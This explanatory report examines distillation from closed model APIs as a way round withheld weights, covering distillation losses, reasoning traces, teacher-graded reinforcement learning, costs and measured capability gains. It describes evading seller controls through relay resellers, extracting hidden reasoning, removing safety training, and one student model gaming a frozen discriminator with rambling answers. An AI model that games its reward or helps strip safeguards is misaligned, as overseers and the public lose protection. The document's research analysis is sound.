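# Distillation from closed model APIs as a way round withheld weights

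## What is distillation through an API, and how does it get round withheld weights?

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes it as a cheap way to move skills from a large model into a small one with little loss of performance. When a company sells access to a strong model, a rival can become a customer, store the model's answers and train its own model on them. If the rival then offers that model for download, some of the ability that the first company kept behind a paid service becomes public, even though the first company never released its model's weights.

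A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it without the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Software builders usually use an application programming interface (API), a paid channel through which a program sends a request and receives an answer. Companies that report distillation count it in exchanges, each made up of one request and its answer.

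Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Distillers value this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, because it shows the steps to a result as well as the result. Companies that sell such models typically hide the full trace from customers, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but distillers try to extract it anyway.

### Why some developers withhold weights

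Developers withhold weights partly for commercial reasons, since a customer with a copy of the model has little need to pay for its answers. They also do it for safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the model further and undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed only about one hundred training examples for a similar attack. Zhan and colleagues stripped the protections from a closed model through a service that let customers fine-tune it, but with public weights the removal costs far less and nobody can reverse it. The models in these experiments are old, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still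 describes fundamental limits on how thoroughly a developer can safeguard an open-weight model.

A developer also cannot take back weights once they are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, because the risks cross borders and persist. A developer that sells answers through an API can close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Companies disagree about whether this difference justifies keeping weights closed. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed models at the frontier, while Nvidia, Meta and the model-hosting company Hugging Face favour open weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights,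 and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them.

In a restraint pledge, developers promise not to release the weights of models above some level of capability. The pledge binds only the developers who make it, and a single capable developer outside it can undo their restraint by publishing a comparable model for anyone to download. Without distillation, that developer would normally have to reach the capability through its own research, which would delay publication. Distillation can shorten that work by letting the developer train its model on answers from the paid services of the developers who made the pledge. The remaining delay depends on how much of the original models' ability the new model learns from those answers.

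### The route in four steps

1. A leading developer trains a model, keeps the weights and sells answers through an API. It could close this door by offering the model only inside its own products. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), doubts that any leading laboratory will risk giving up its API, because the API is too basic a part of what it sells.

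2. An uncommitted developer writes a large number of requests, sends them to the closed model and stores the answers. If the seller refuses to deal with it, it can go through a transfer station, a reseller that relays requests and hides who sent them.

3. It trains its own model on what it has collected. In the simplest case the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, though the developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. The developer must bring its own starting model, computing power and engineers. Lambert notes in Interconnects that answers from a given teacher sometimes make a student worse, so that fitting them into a training programme is a research problem in itself.

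4. It publishes the student's weights. A developer that has saved on research can afford to serve its model at little or no cost, or simply to give it away, as Wildeford observes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Other developers can then distil from the published model in turn, and no seller stands in the way.

The last step is common among the accused companies. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that the big American cloud platforms host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, three Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of copying its Claude models. It is harder to show that a particular published model got its abilities from a particular set of answers. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from another American think tank,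 the Special Competitive Studies Project, diagrams much the same pathway from relay to API to student to reuse, but cautions that the diagram illustrates a mechanism and does not trace the chain for every model. A developer's use of a transfer station does not prove that it is distilling either, because these resellers also have other customers.

### Theft, extraction and replication

Distillation is different from literally stealing a model, although American legislators tend to describe it as theft; one bill before Congress is titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. To steal a model, an intruder has to obtain the file of weights, which for a leading model probably runs to several terabytes, as Toner (2026) explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The thief then has all the model's capabilities without needing the research team, the months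 of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Distillation cannot provide the whole model in this way, but it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own.

The distiller also never enters the other company's internal systems. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, stresses that the model stays a black box to the distiller, who sees only requests and answers, not the code or weights behind them. This is a problem for a restraint pledge, because companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights against hackers and disloyal staff, and distillation bypasses those defences. As CNAS notes, it needs no access to the weights.

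Computer-security researchers use a broader term, model extraction, for copying a model through its API. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied simple models such as decision trees with high fidelity and a moderate number of queries. *Watermark Basins* (2026) classes unauthorised distillation as model extraction because both rely on queries alone, without access to the target's weights or training data. Some extraction work, however, tries to recover the weights themselves. In 2024 researchers used carefully designed queries to recover the projection layers of commercial language models. These layers convert a model's internal state into scores for the next piece of text, but they are only one component and are not useful alone. *DistillGuard* (2026) separates such attempts to recover weights or architecture from distillation,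 which copies a model's behaviour and may produce a student whose weights have nothing in common with the teacher's.

The remaining possibility is independent replication, in which a developer reaches the same capability with its own data and research and never trains on the other model's answers. Outsiders find it hard to tell this from distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, and CNAS, which regards distillation as a serious threat, concedes that two explanations fit equally well. Programming skill may be easier to extract through an API, or Chinese developers may be putting scarce resources into skills that earn money. A single model can also combine distillation with independent work. Toner told the senators that Chinese researchers are genuinely innovative and that distillation is unlikely to be the only, or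 even the main, reason they keep up.

### What the student does not receive

The student's developer receives the teacher's answers, which are mostly text, but not its weights or training data, although the answers reflect what the teacher learned from that data. The student gets its weights from its own training. Its architecture, the design that determines how those weights combine, can differ from the teacher's in size and type.

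Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who introduced the technique as "knowledge distillation" in 2015, trained a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to the possible outputs. Those probabilities carry far more information than the teacher's final output alone, but companies that sell answers through an API usually do not expose them in the form this method needs. Developers instead collect finished answers and train their own models to predict them, so Lambert argues in Interconnects that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation.

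Distillation does not transfer the teacher's full ability either, and the American government and less alarmed observers agree on this. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum quoted by Asia Times that models from unauthorised campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), adds that distillation does not remove the need for advanced computing power, though it can preserve selected skills in smaller and cheaper systems.

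The safeguards matter more to the case for withholding weights. Some of them, such as filters on requests and answers or account monitoring, are outside the model, so collecting its answers does not copy them. Others are refusals that the model learned in training. A student model would learn these mainly from examples of refusal, and a developer that wants programming skill would collect few of those because it asks programming questions. The Frontier Model Forum therefore expects distilled models to keep strong coding abilities while learning little, if any, of the teacher's safety training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also says such models are unlikely to retain the safeguards, and warns that the risk multiplies when their developers publish the weights.

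The reasoning is plausible, but both documents come from the side that complains of being copied, and neither reports a test. Sokhansanj lists whether distillation transfers or removes safeguards among the questions a government institute should still investigate. The student's developer may add its own safeguards, but once it publishes the weights, other people can remove those safeguards as easily as they can from any other open-weight model.

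### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Hardly anyone objects to distillation itself. Google distils its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics routinely distil from commercial models for research, which companies mostly accept so long as the result does not compete with them, according to Toner. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distilling its models. Three US security agencies recognised distillation as legitimate and useful even in their September 2026 joint advisory against Chinese companies, Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* (2026) reports. Chinese officials made a similar defence to their American counterparts in July, calling distillation a standard technique.

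The dispute is over permission. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company, or when the teacher is an open model whose licence permits it. Unauthorised distillation breaks the terms set by the teacher's developer. Companies and officials also call it illicit or adversarial distillation, or a distillation attack. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", as quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

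Some definitions are narrower, and the choice of definition affects who is accused. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction at scale that serves a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in the Musk v. Altman trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The CNAS definition excludes that conduct, though one based on terms of service could include it.

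Distillation that the developer permits can also put a capability into public weights. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its own premium model into smaller versions and released them as open-weight models.

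## How is a model trained on another model's answers?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more, and then picks one. Distillation in its original form uses all of these probabilities, but a customer of a closed model usually sees only the chosen tokens.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

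Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained student classifiers of images and speech on the full set of probabilities that a teacher classifier gave to the possible labels. A good classifier that correctly labels a picture of a BMW still gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between these two probabilities shows how the classifier generalises, and the label "BMW" alone leaves it out. The researchers first raised the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution, because otherwise the smallest probabilities would have had almost no effect on training.

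"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. When every 3 was removed from its training examples, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after one setting was adjusted at the end of training. It could do this because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like.

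Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to machine translation, where the student matched the teacher's probabilities for each successive word. Today's version for language models works in the same way at every token. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, gives the quantity that training minimises, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. If q(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and p(v) is the student's, then at each position

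D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · ln( q(v) / p(v) ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "The road was closed because of the".

| Next token | Teacher, q | Student, p | q · ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.392 |
| ice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| parade | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.253 |

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training changes the student's weights to lower the divergence, here by making "snow" more probable and "parade" less probable. The student also learns from this one position that "ice" is twice as likely as "parade", although the teacher may write neither word.

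### Training on text alone

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out that this method needs the teacher's full distribution over next tokens and a tokenizer that the teacher and student share. A tokenizer is the scheme that cuts text into tokens. If the teacher treats "snowfall" as one token and the student treats it as two, their lists of probabilities do not line up. The strongest closed models usually provide neither the distribution nor a shared tokenizer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that early APIs widely returned some token probabilities, but that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

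Kim and Rush had already worked out a substitute, for a different reason. They wanted the student to match the probability that the teacher gave to each complete translation, and no computer can sum over all possible translations. So they replaced the sum with a single translation, the most probable one that a search through the teacher's outputs could find, and trained the student to reproduce it. Developers who distil from an API do much the same with an answer that the teacher has sampled. For a request x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, they minimise

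L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. At each position the student has the request and the part of the answer that comes before, and training raises the probability that it gives to the token the teacher actually wrote next. If the teacher wrote "snow" in the example above, the loss at that position is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and it shrinks towards zero as the student becomes certain of "snow". This is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. *SODA* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes it as the dominant approach to distilling from closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, and notes that the loss counts only the tokens of the answer and not those of the request.

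In principle, the two objectives have the same target. If a copier could make the teacher continue the same sentence thousands of times, "snow" would appear in about 70% of the continuations, "ice" in 20% and "parade" in 10%. The average loss would then equal the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so the same student would minimise both. In practice, the copier gets only one draw at each position in a long answer, while the original method provides the whole distribution, so the copier needs many answers to compensate. Still, a single answer can carry a lot of information. The translations that Kim and Rush trained on accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in their German–English experiments, yet a much smaller student roughly matched the teacher's performance.

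Another drawback of text is that it mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing. A student fine-tuned on the text has to learn both, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* finds that learning the style significantly worsens a small student's performance. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. Their fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than a student trained by a different method did, but its answers received lower scores.

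One explanation is that the loss is very large when the teacher writes something to which the student gave a low probability. A student too small to imitate everything therefore lowers its loss by spreading probability over all the kinds of output the teacher produces. In a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, a simple student trained this way put probability on all ten, including ones the teacher seldom produced.

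### From prompts to a fine-tuned student

In the published pipeline, a developer first collects prompts. These do not need reference answers, because the teacher model supplies them. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, therefore classes the method as a way to create extra training data. *DistillGuard* used 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. Ye and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

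Good prompts can be hard to get, at least for a developer that wants a particular skill. Libon and colleagues distinguish the number of distinct prompts a copier has from the number of calls it can make, because writing a new high-quality prompt costs more than repeating a call. A copier with more calls than prompts can ask the same question several times and keep the best answer. It can also have the teacher write the questions. Anthropic claims that the developers it accuses of copying Claude sought either answers to train on directly or tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

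The developer then filters what it has collected. It can compare the final answer to a math problem with a known solution, run a program against tests, and delete answers that are repetitive or cut off. It does this on its own computers, where the seller has no control over it. Some of the collected text never becomes training data. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation uses a strong model to process and refine existing data, so many tokens go into producing a few good ones.

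Fine-tuning is ordinary engineering. *DistillGuard* kept the student's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, passing over the data three times. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model on 128 H200 processors, also in three passes. The peak learning rate was a tenth of its value in the original training, so that each example changed the weights only slightly. The version that reasons before it answers took about 167 billion tokens of this training, and the version that answers directly took 47 billion. A copier would follow the same steps with the teacher's answers as the data, though neither run was itself unauthorised distillation.

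A developer can also use such material before fine-tuning, in the late part of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from Lambert's institute, compares two runs of 100 billion tokens at that stage. Adding instructions and reasoning traces to the mix raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and improved scores on every other group of tests. Estimates of how much a copier could use should therefore count a stronger model's answers in pretraining data as well as in the fine-tuning set.

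### Why reasoning traces teach more than final answers

The training objective explains much of why reasoning is valuable as training data. An answer such as "42" adds one or two terms to the sum, which don't show how to reach it. A 500-token solution adds 500 terms, each training the student to take the next step given the steps before it. Libon and colleagues describe the benefit as learning how to break a problem down. Given a new problem, the student can then write out intermediate results and build on them instead of having to produce the answer at once.

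In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, before training it further. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the same model scored 24% when it answered directly and 70% when it reasoned first.

*DistillGuard* tested how removing the working from a teacher's answers affects the student model trained on them. A student trained on answers with the working scored 67.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while an otherwise identical student trained on only the results scored 31.4%. Programming scores did not fall, since a program contains its own steps even without comments.

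The teacher ran with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so the missing material was the explanation in its ordinary visible answers, and the experiment did not directly test the hidden traces that companies now guard. Part of the fall may also have come from the student learning to give bare results after training on thousands of them. The scores for Qwen3-4B suggest that this alone could make a capable model perform much worse.

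A developer that cannot see a model's hidden reasoning trace can ask the model to write a substitute. Anthropic says DeepSeek did this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. To be useful for training, the substitute probably doesn't have to resemble the original trace, as long as its steps are sound and lead to the right answer. Where answers can be checked, the developer can discard the substitutes that reach the wrong one.

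### The teacher as grader

In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher supplies examples, but a developer can also use it as a judge in reinforcement learning. The student attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A computer can often score mathematics and programming automatically. Essays and medical questions usually have no such check, so a strong model that can mark the attempts is very useful.

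In the simplest version, the teacher gives an overall mark. Hong and colleagues, who work at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Tencent, use a more elaborate method with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher. For each question, they collect four answers from the teacher and eight attempts from the student. The teacher compares the two groups and writes between four and twelve yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5, covering what its own answers do well and the student's do badly. It then marks each attempt against the list without being told which model wrote it. The attempt's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and the training algorithm favours attempts that score higher than the others in their group.

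One example problem is, in effect, whether n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 can be a multiple of 2024. It cannot, because the first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even. The whole expression is therefore odd, while 2024 is even. One attempt factorised the expression correctly and argued coherently but missed the general proof. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. The teacher's five criteria had a total weight of 22. The partly correct attempt earned 17, for a reward of 0.77, and the invented one earned 5, for a reward of 0.23. When the teacher gave a single overall mark instead, the attempts received 0.70 and 0.55, because a tidy layout had partly hidden the bad logic. The student learns from differences between attempts, and the difference was more than three times as large with the list of criteria as with the single mark.

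The crude mark did surprisingly well over a full training run, raising the student's direct-answer score on AIME 2024 to 62.5%, against 65.0% for the complete method. With the crude mark, the student trains only on its own attempts and the numerical marks they receive, never on text the teacher wrote. A seller that looks for customers collecting long, polished answers might not notice one that sends in long attempts and receives short verdicts.

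There is some evidence that copiers have tried using a closed model as a reward model, the component that supplies scores in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek's requests included grading against rubrics, which made Claude serve as the reward model. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks DeepSeek may have been experimenting with rubrics, but that a live reinforcement learning run is extremely unlikely because access was so widely distributed.

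### The student has to make its own attempts

A student model trained only on the teacher's text learns to continue text that the teacher began. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and the teacher's answers contain few examples of recovering from those mistakes. On-policy training instead uses text that the student generates, and reinforcement learning at scale depends on it.

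Lambert regards reinforcement learning as the main limit on distillation. The best models now need large amounts of it, most of the computing goes into generating the student's attempts, and those attempts cannot come from another model. A copier can buy answers and perhaps verdicts, but must still run its own student millions of times on chips it owns or rents. He says he had therefore expected the controversy over distillation to die down. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, he reports that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning was enough by itself at the sizes his team trained, which supports his view that both are needed.

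Since late 2025 several groups have shown how to give a student feedback on its own attempts when the teacher returns only text. Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, train a second model to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's. This discriminator begins as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score D, and it minimises

−ln σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) ),

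where σ is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The student meanwhile learns by reinforcement to raise its own score. Once the developer has collected the teacher's answers, the method makes no further calls to the teacher. The discriminator does have to keep learning alongside the student. When the researchers froze it, the student found a way to cheat within about 300 training steps, winning high scores with rambling answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

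On general chat, the method beat plain fine-tuning for all five students tested. It helped much less with mathematics when Hong and colleagues compared it with their own method, grading by the teacher. It raised Qwen3-4B's direct-answer score on AIME 2024 by about 3 points, while grading by the teacher raised it by about 40. They suspect that the discriminator could too easily tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and so gave all the student's attempts similarly low scores.

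Hong and colleagues also compared text with probabilities directly, using an open-weight teacher that provides both. Averaged over four mathematics tests, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers closed about 4% of the gap between student and teacher. On-policy training with the teacher's probabilities closed 42%, and grading from text alone closed 74%. They traced the difference to what the grades and probabilities measure. When they ranked attempts at AIME problems by grade, correct attempts usually came above incorrect ones, giving a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by the probability the teacher assigned to each attempt scored 0.35, worse than chance, seemingly because the teacher assigned higher probability to fluent reasoning in its own style than to correct reasoning in another.

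If that holds more widely, a company that hides its model's probabilities gives up little to customers but also gains less protection than the 2015 theory would suggest. It is too early to assume this, because the comparison covers one student with four billion weights, in one subject, by researchers testing their own method. The student also answered directly, without reasoning first. When the researchers let it reason first, with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, training added only 5 points on AIME 2024, so much of the larger gain may have come from drawing out an ability the student already had.

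None of this work removes the limit Lambert describes. In both methods the student still writes every attempt it learns from, and the researchers have replaced only the source of the feedback. Hong and colleagues needed modest computing for their experiments. They used eight A100 processors and estimated the API fees for a full training run at about $1,500. But the computing needed grows with the size of the student and the length of its attempts, and a developer that wants to rival a leading model needs a large student working on long tasks.

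Anthropic considers distillation a serious threat and Lambert doubts that it is crucial to the Chinese developers' progress, but both stress the importance of chips. Anthropic says that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, and uses this to argue for export controls. Lambert expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation. He adds that the API partly makes up for a shortage of chips, because a developer that cannot buy enough processors can pay to have a seller's processors generate its training data. The developer cannot shift the student model's own attempts to the seller in the same way.

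### What the answers cost

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had counted over 16 million exchanges across three campaigns, but did not say how long they were. Lambert guessed in Interconnects that each exchange might run to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. The table uses that range to give a rough estimate of the cost, assuming every token is billed as output at $25 per million. It also shows the smallest of the three campaigns for comparison.

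| Exchanges reported by Anthropic | At 10,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million (all three campaigns) | 160 billion tokens, $4 million | 400 billion tokens, $10 million |
| 150,000 (smallest campaign) | 1.5 billion tokens, $37,500 | 3.75 billion tokens, $93,750 |

For a given number of tokens, these sums are upper bounds, because sellers charge less for tokens in a request than for tokens in an answer. The actual cost could be much lower. Most of the reported exchanges involved programming and software tools, where a program typically resends the whole conversation with each new request, so input far outweighs output. The number of tokens is much less certain than the price, since it is one company's count of the traffic it detected and attributed, multiplied by an outsider's guess.

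The volume is large compared with published training sets. Lambert puts the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 at 20 billion tokens, so the reported exchanges would amount to between 8 and 20 times as much. He considers a tenfold increase in such a set very reasonable. Mellum2's 167 billion tokens came from three passes over the same data, so about 56 billion were distinct, between a seventh and a third of the estimate for the campaigns. These comparisons overstate how much usable training data the campaigns produced, because the published figures describe finished training sets, while the estimate covers raw traffic, including repeated input and answers that a filter would reject.

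Lambert calls quantity a crude measure. He considers 150,000 exchanges barely a substantive experiment for a developer of DeepSeek's size. Yet Ye and colleagues measurably improved several small models with 200,000 answers, and *DistillGuard* used 10,000. The effect of a given number of exchanges depends on the student's size, its existing abilities and how narrow the skill is.

Toner told the senators that training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $10 million is small by comparison, though it covers only the answers and not the student's training.

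## How much capability does a model gain this way?

Researchers often report the gain from distillation as the share of the gap between student and teacher that training closes. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that summarise and classify text, computes it as

share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before).

A student that rises from 20 to 50 when its teacher scores 80 has closed half the gap. The share of the gap closed can differ greatly between skills. In one study, a student with fewer than a billion weights closed 92% of the gap on the length of its summaries, but only 12% on their faithfulness to the source text. The share becomes unstable when the student and teacher start with similar scores, so the scores themselves matter too.

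### The imitation models of 2023

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on answers from OpenAI's models. Two well-known results were Alpaca, from Stanford, and Vicuna, whose developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitation models.

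*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* tested models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights, trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations gathered from public websites and chat channels. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better. On standard tests of knowledge and programming, however, the models did no better than before this training, and adding more ChatGPT data did not help. The table gives their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

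| Student | Before training | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the targeted training, the researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the test. Training on these closed 64% of the gap for the larger student, whereas training on broad conversations had widened it.

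The crowd workers had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. One student's explanation of a point about machine learning was as confident and well organised as ChatGPT's but entirely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding ChatGPT data. They noted that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used ChatGPT to grade the student models' attempts. Their data came from everyday conversations and included no long reasoning traces.

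### Reasoning traces in 2025

In early 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, along with several smaller models it had fine-tuned on R1's output. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, lists distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and reports that those built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples.

At about the same time, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student could gain a lot from only 1,000 examples. The researchers collected answers and reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. Training raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 8 of the 30 problems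 to 15. When the researchers also made it keep working by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, it solved 17, compared with its teacher's 18.

Their comparison includes three other students of the same size:

| Student (32 billion weights) | Teacher | Examples | Student's AIME 2024 score | Teacher's score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without the added "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70% |
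| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 71% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% | 69% |
| R1-Distill | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% | 86% |

The last column uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score of 26.7% as the starting point for every student. This is exact for s1 but approximate for the others, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little.

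Even so, the number of examples is a poor guide to the gain. R1-Distill was trained on 47 times as many examples as Bespoke-32B, from the same teacher, but scored only 9 points higher. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student on all 59,000 examples, it solved one more problem than with the selected 1,000, and training took 394 processor-hours instead of 7. A student trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples solved only 11 problems. A developer that selects well may therefore need far fewer exchanges than the companies count in the campaigns against them.

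The students gained less in science than in mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level questions, s1 rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. R1-Distill reached 62.1%, which closed 58% of the gap between the 49.0% starting score and R1's 71.5%. In mathematics, it closed 86% of the gap.

An automatic grader judged only 54% of the answers in s1's training set to be correct, yet training on them still improved the student model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers suggest that its trillions of tokens of pretraining data already contained a lot of reasoning, and that the examples only activated the ability. Gudibande and colleagues made a similar point about fine-tuning in 2023, but their student models had little ability to activate, while Qwen2.5-32B apparently had a lot.

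DeepSeek also reported that its distilled students did better than small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. A strong teacher can therefore help a developer with a small model more than independent training would. DeepSeek owned the teacher in this case, so the result shows how well distillation works but isn't evidence about whether DeepSeek copied anyone else.

### What studies from 2026 add

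*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used current commercial models as teachers and Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, as the student. The researchers tested the student on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They also trained a control on only the questions and final answers, to separate the effect of the teachers' explanations from the effect of practising on the problems.

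| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Explanations from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Explanations from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, nearly all the gain came from the explanations, even though these were summaries rather than full reasoning traces. On MATH, the control accounted for most of the gain, and the explanations added 1 to 5 points. The starting scores probably understate what the student could do. A model that scores under 1% on school arithmetic is likely failing to give its answers in the form the test expects, so some of the later gain would come from learning that form.

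A student that is already good at the task may gain nothing. In *DistillGuard*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.4% in mathematics before training on answers from Qwen3-14B and 67.8% afterwards. Its programming score fell from 94.5% to 91.5%, while its conversation rating rose from 8.04 to 8.20 out of 10. The researchers suspect that the teacher had little to add because both models come from the same family and share pretraining. The version trained on bare results scored 31.4% in mathematics, less than half the student's original score.

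The student can also be too small to benefit from a better teacher. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher is a program that calls a language model many times along a branching tree of attempts. Extra calls almost always improved the teacher, but a student with 1.7 billion weights showed no clear benefit from the improvement. It performed worse than the teacher even when the researchers trained it for longer or adjusted all of its weights. A student with 4 billion weights outperformed the teacher.

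*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines which problems a distilled student gets better at. Its small students trained on-policy, on their own attempts, and became more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. But their first-attempt scores after training never reached the share of problems they could solve before training when given many attempts. Problems that a student had never solved made up 23% to 60% of the tests but accounted for at most an eighth of the gain.

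Distillation mostly taught these students to do regularly what they could already do occasionally. This is still a gain in capability, because a model that writes a working program once in fifty attempts is much less useful than one that does it nearly every time. A developer who starts with a strong pretrained model can therefore get much more from the same answers than one who starts with a weak model.

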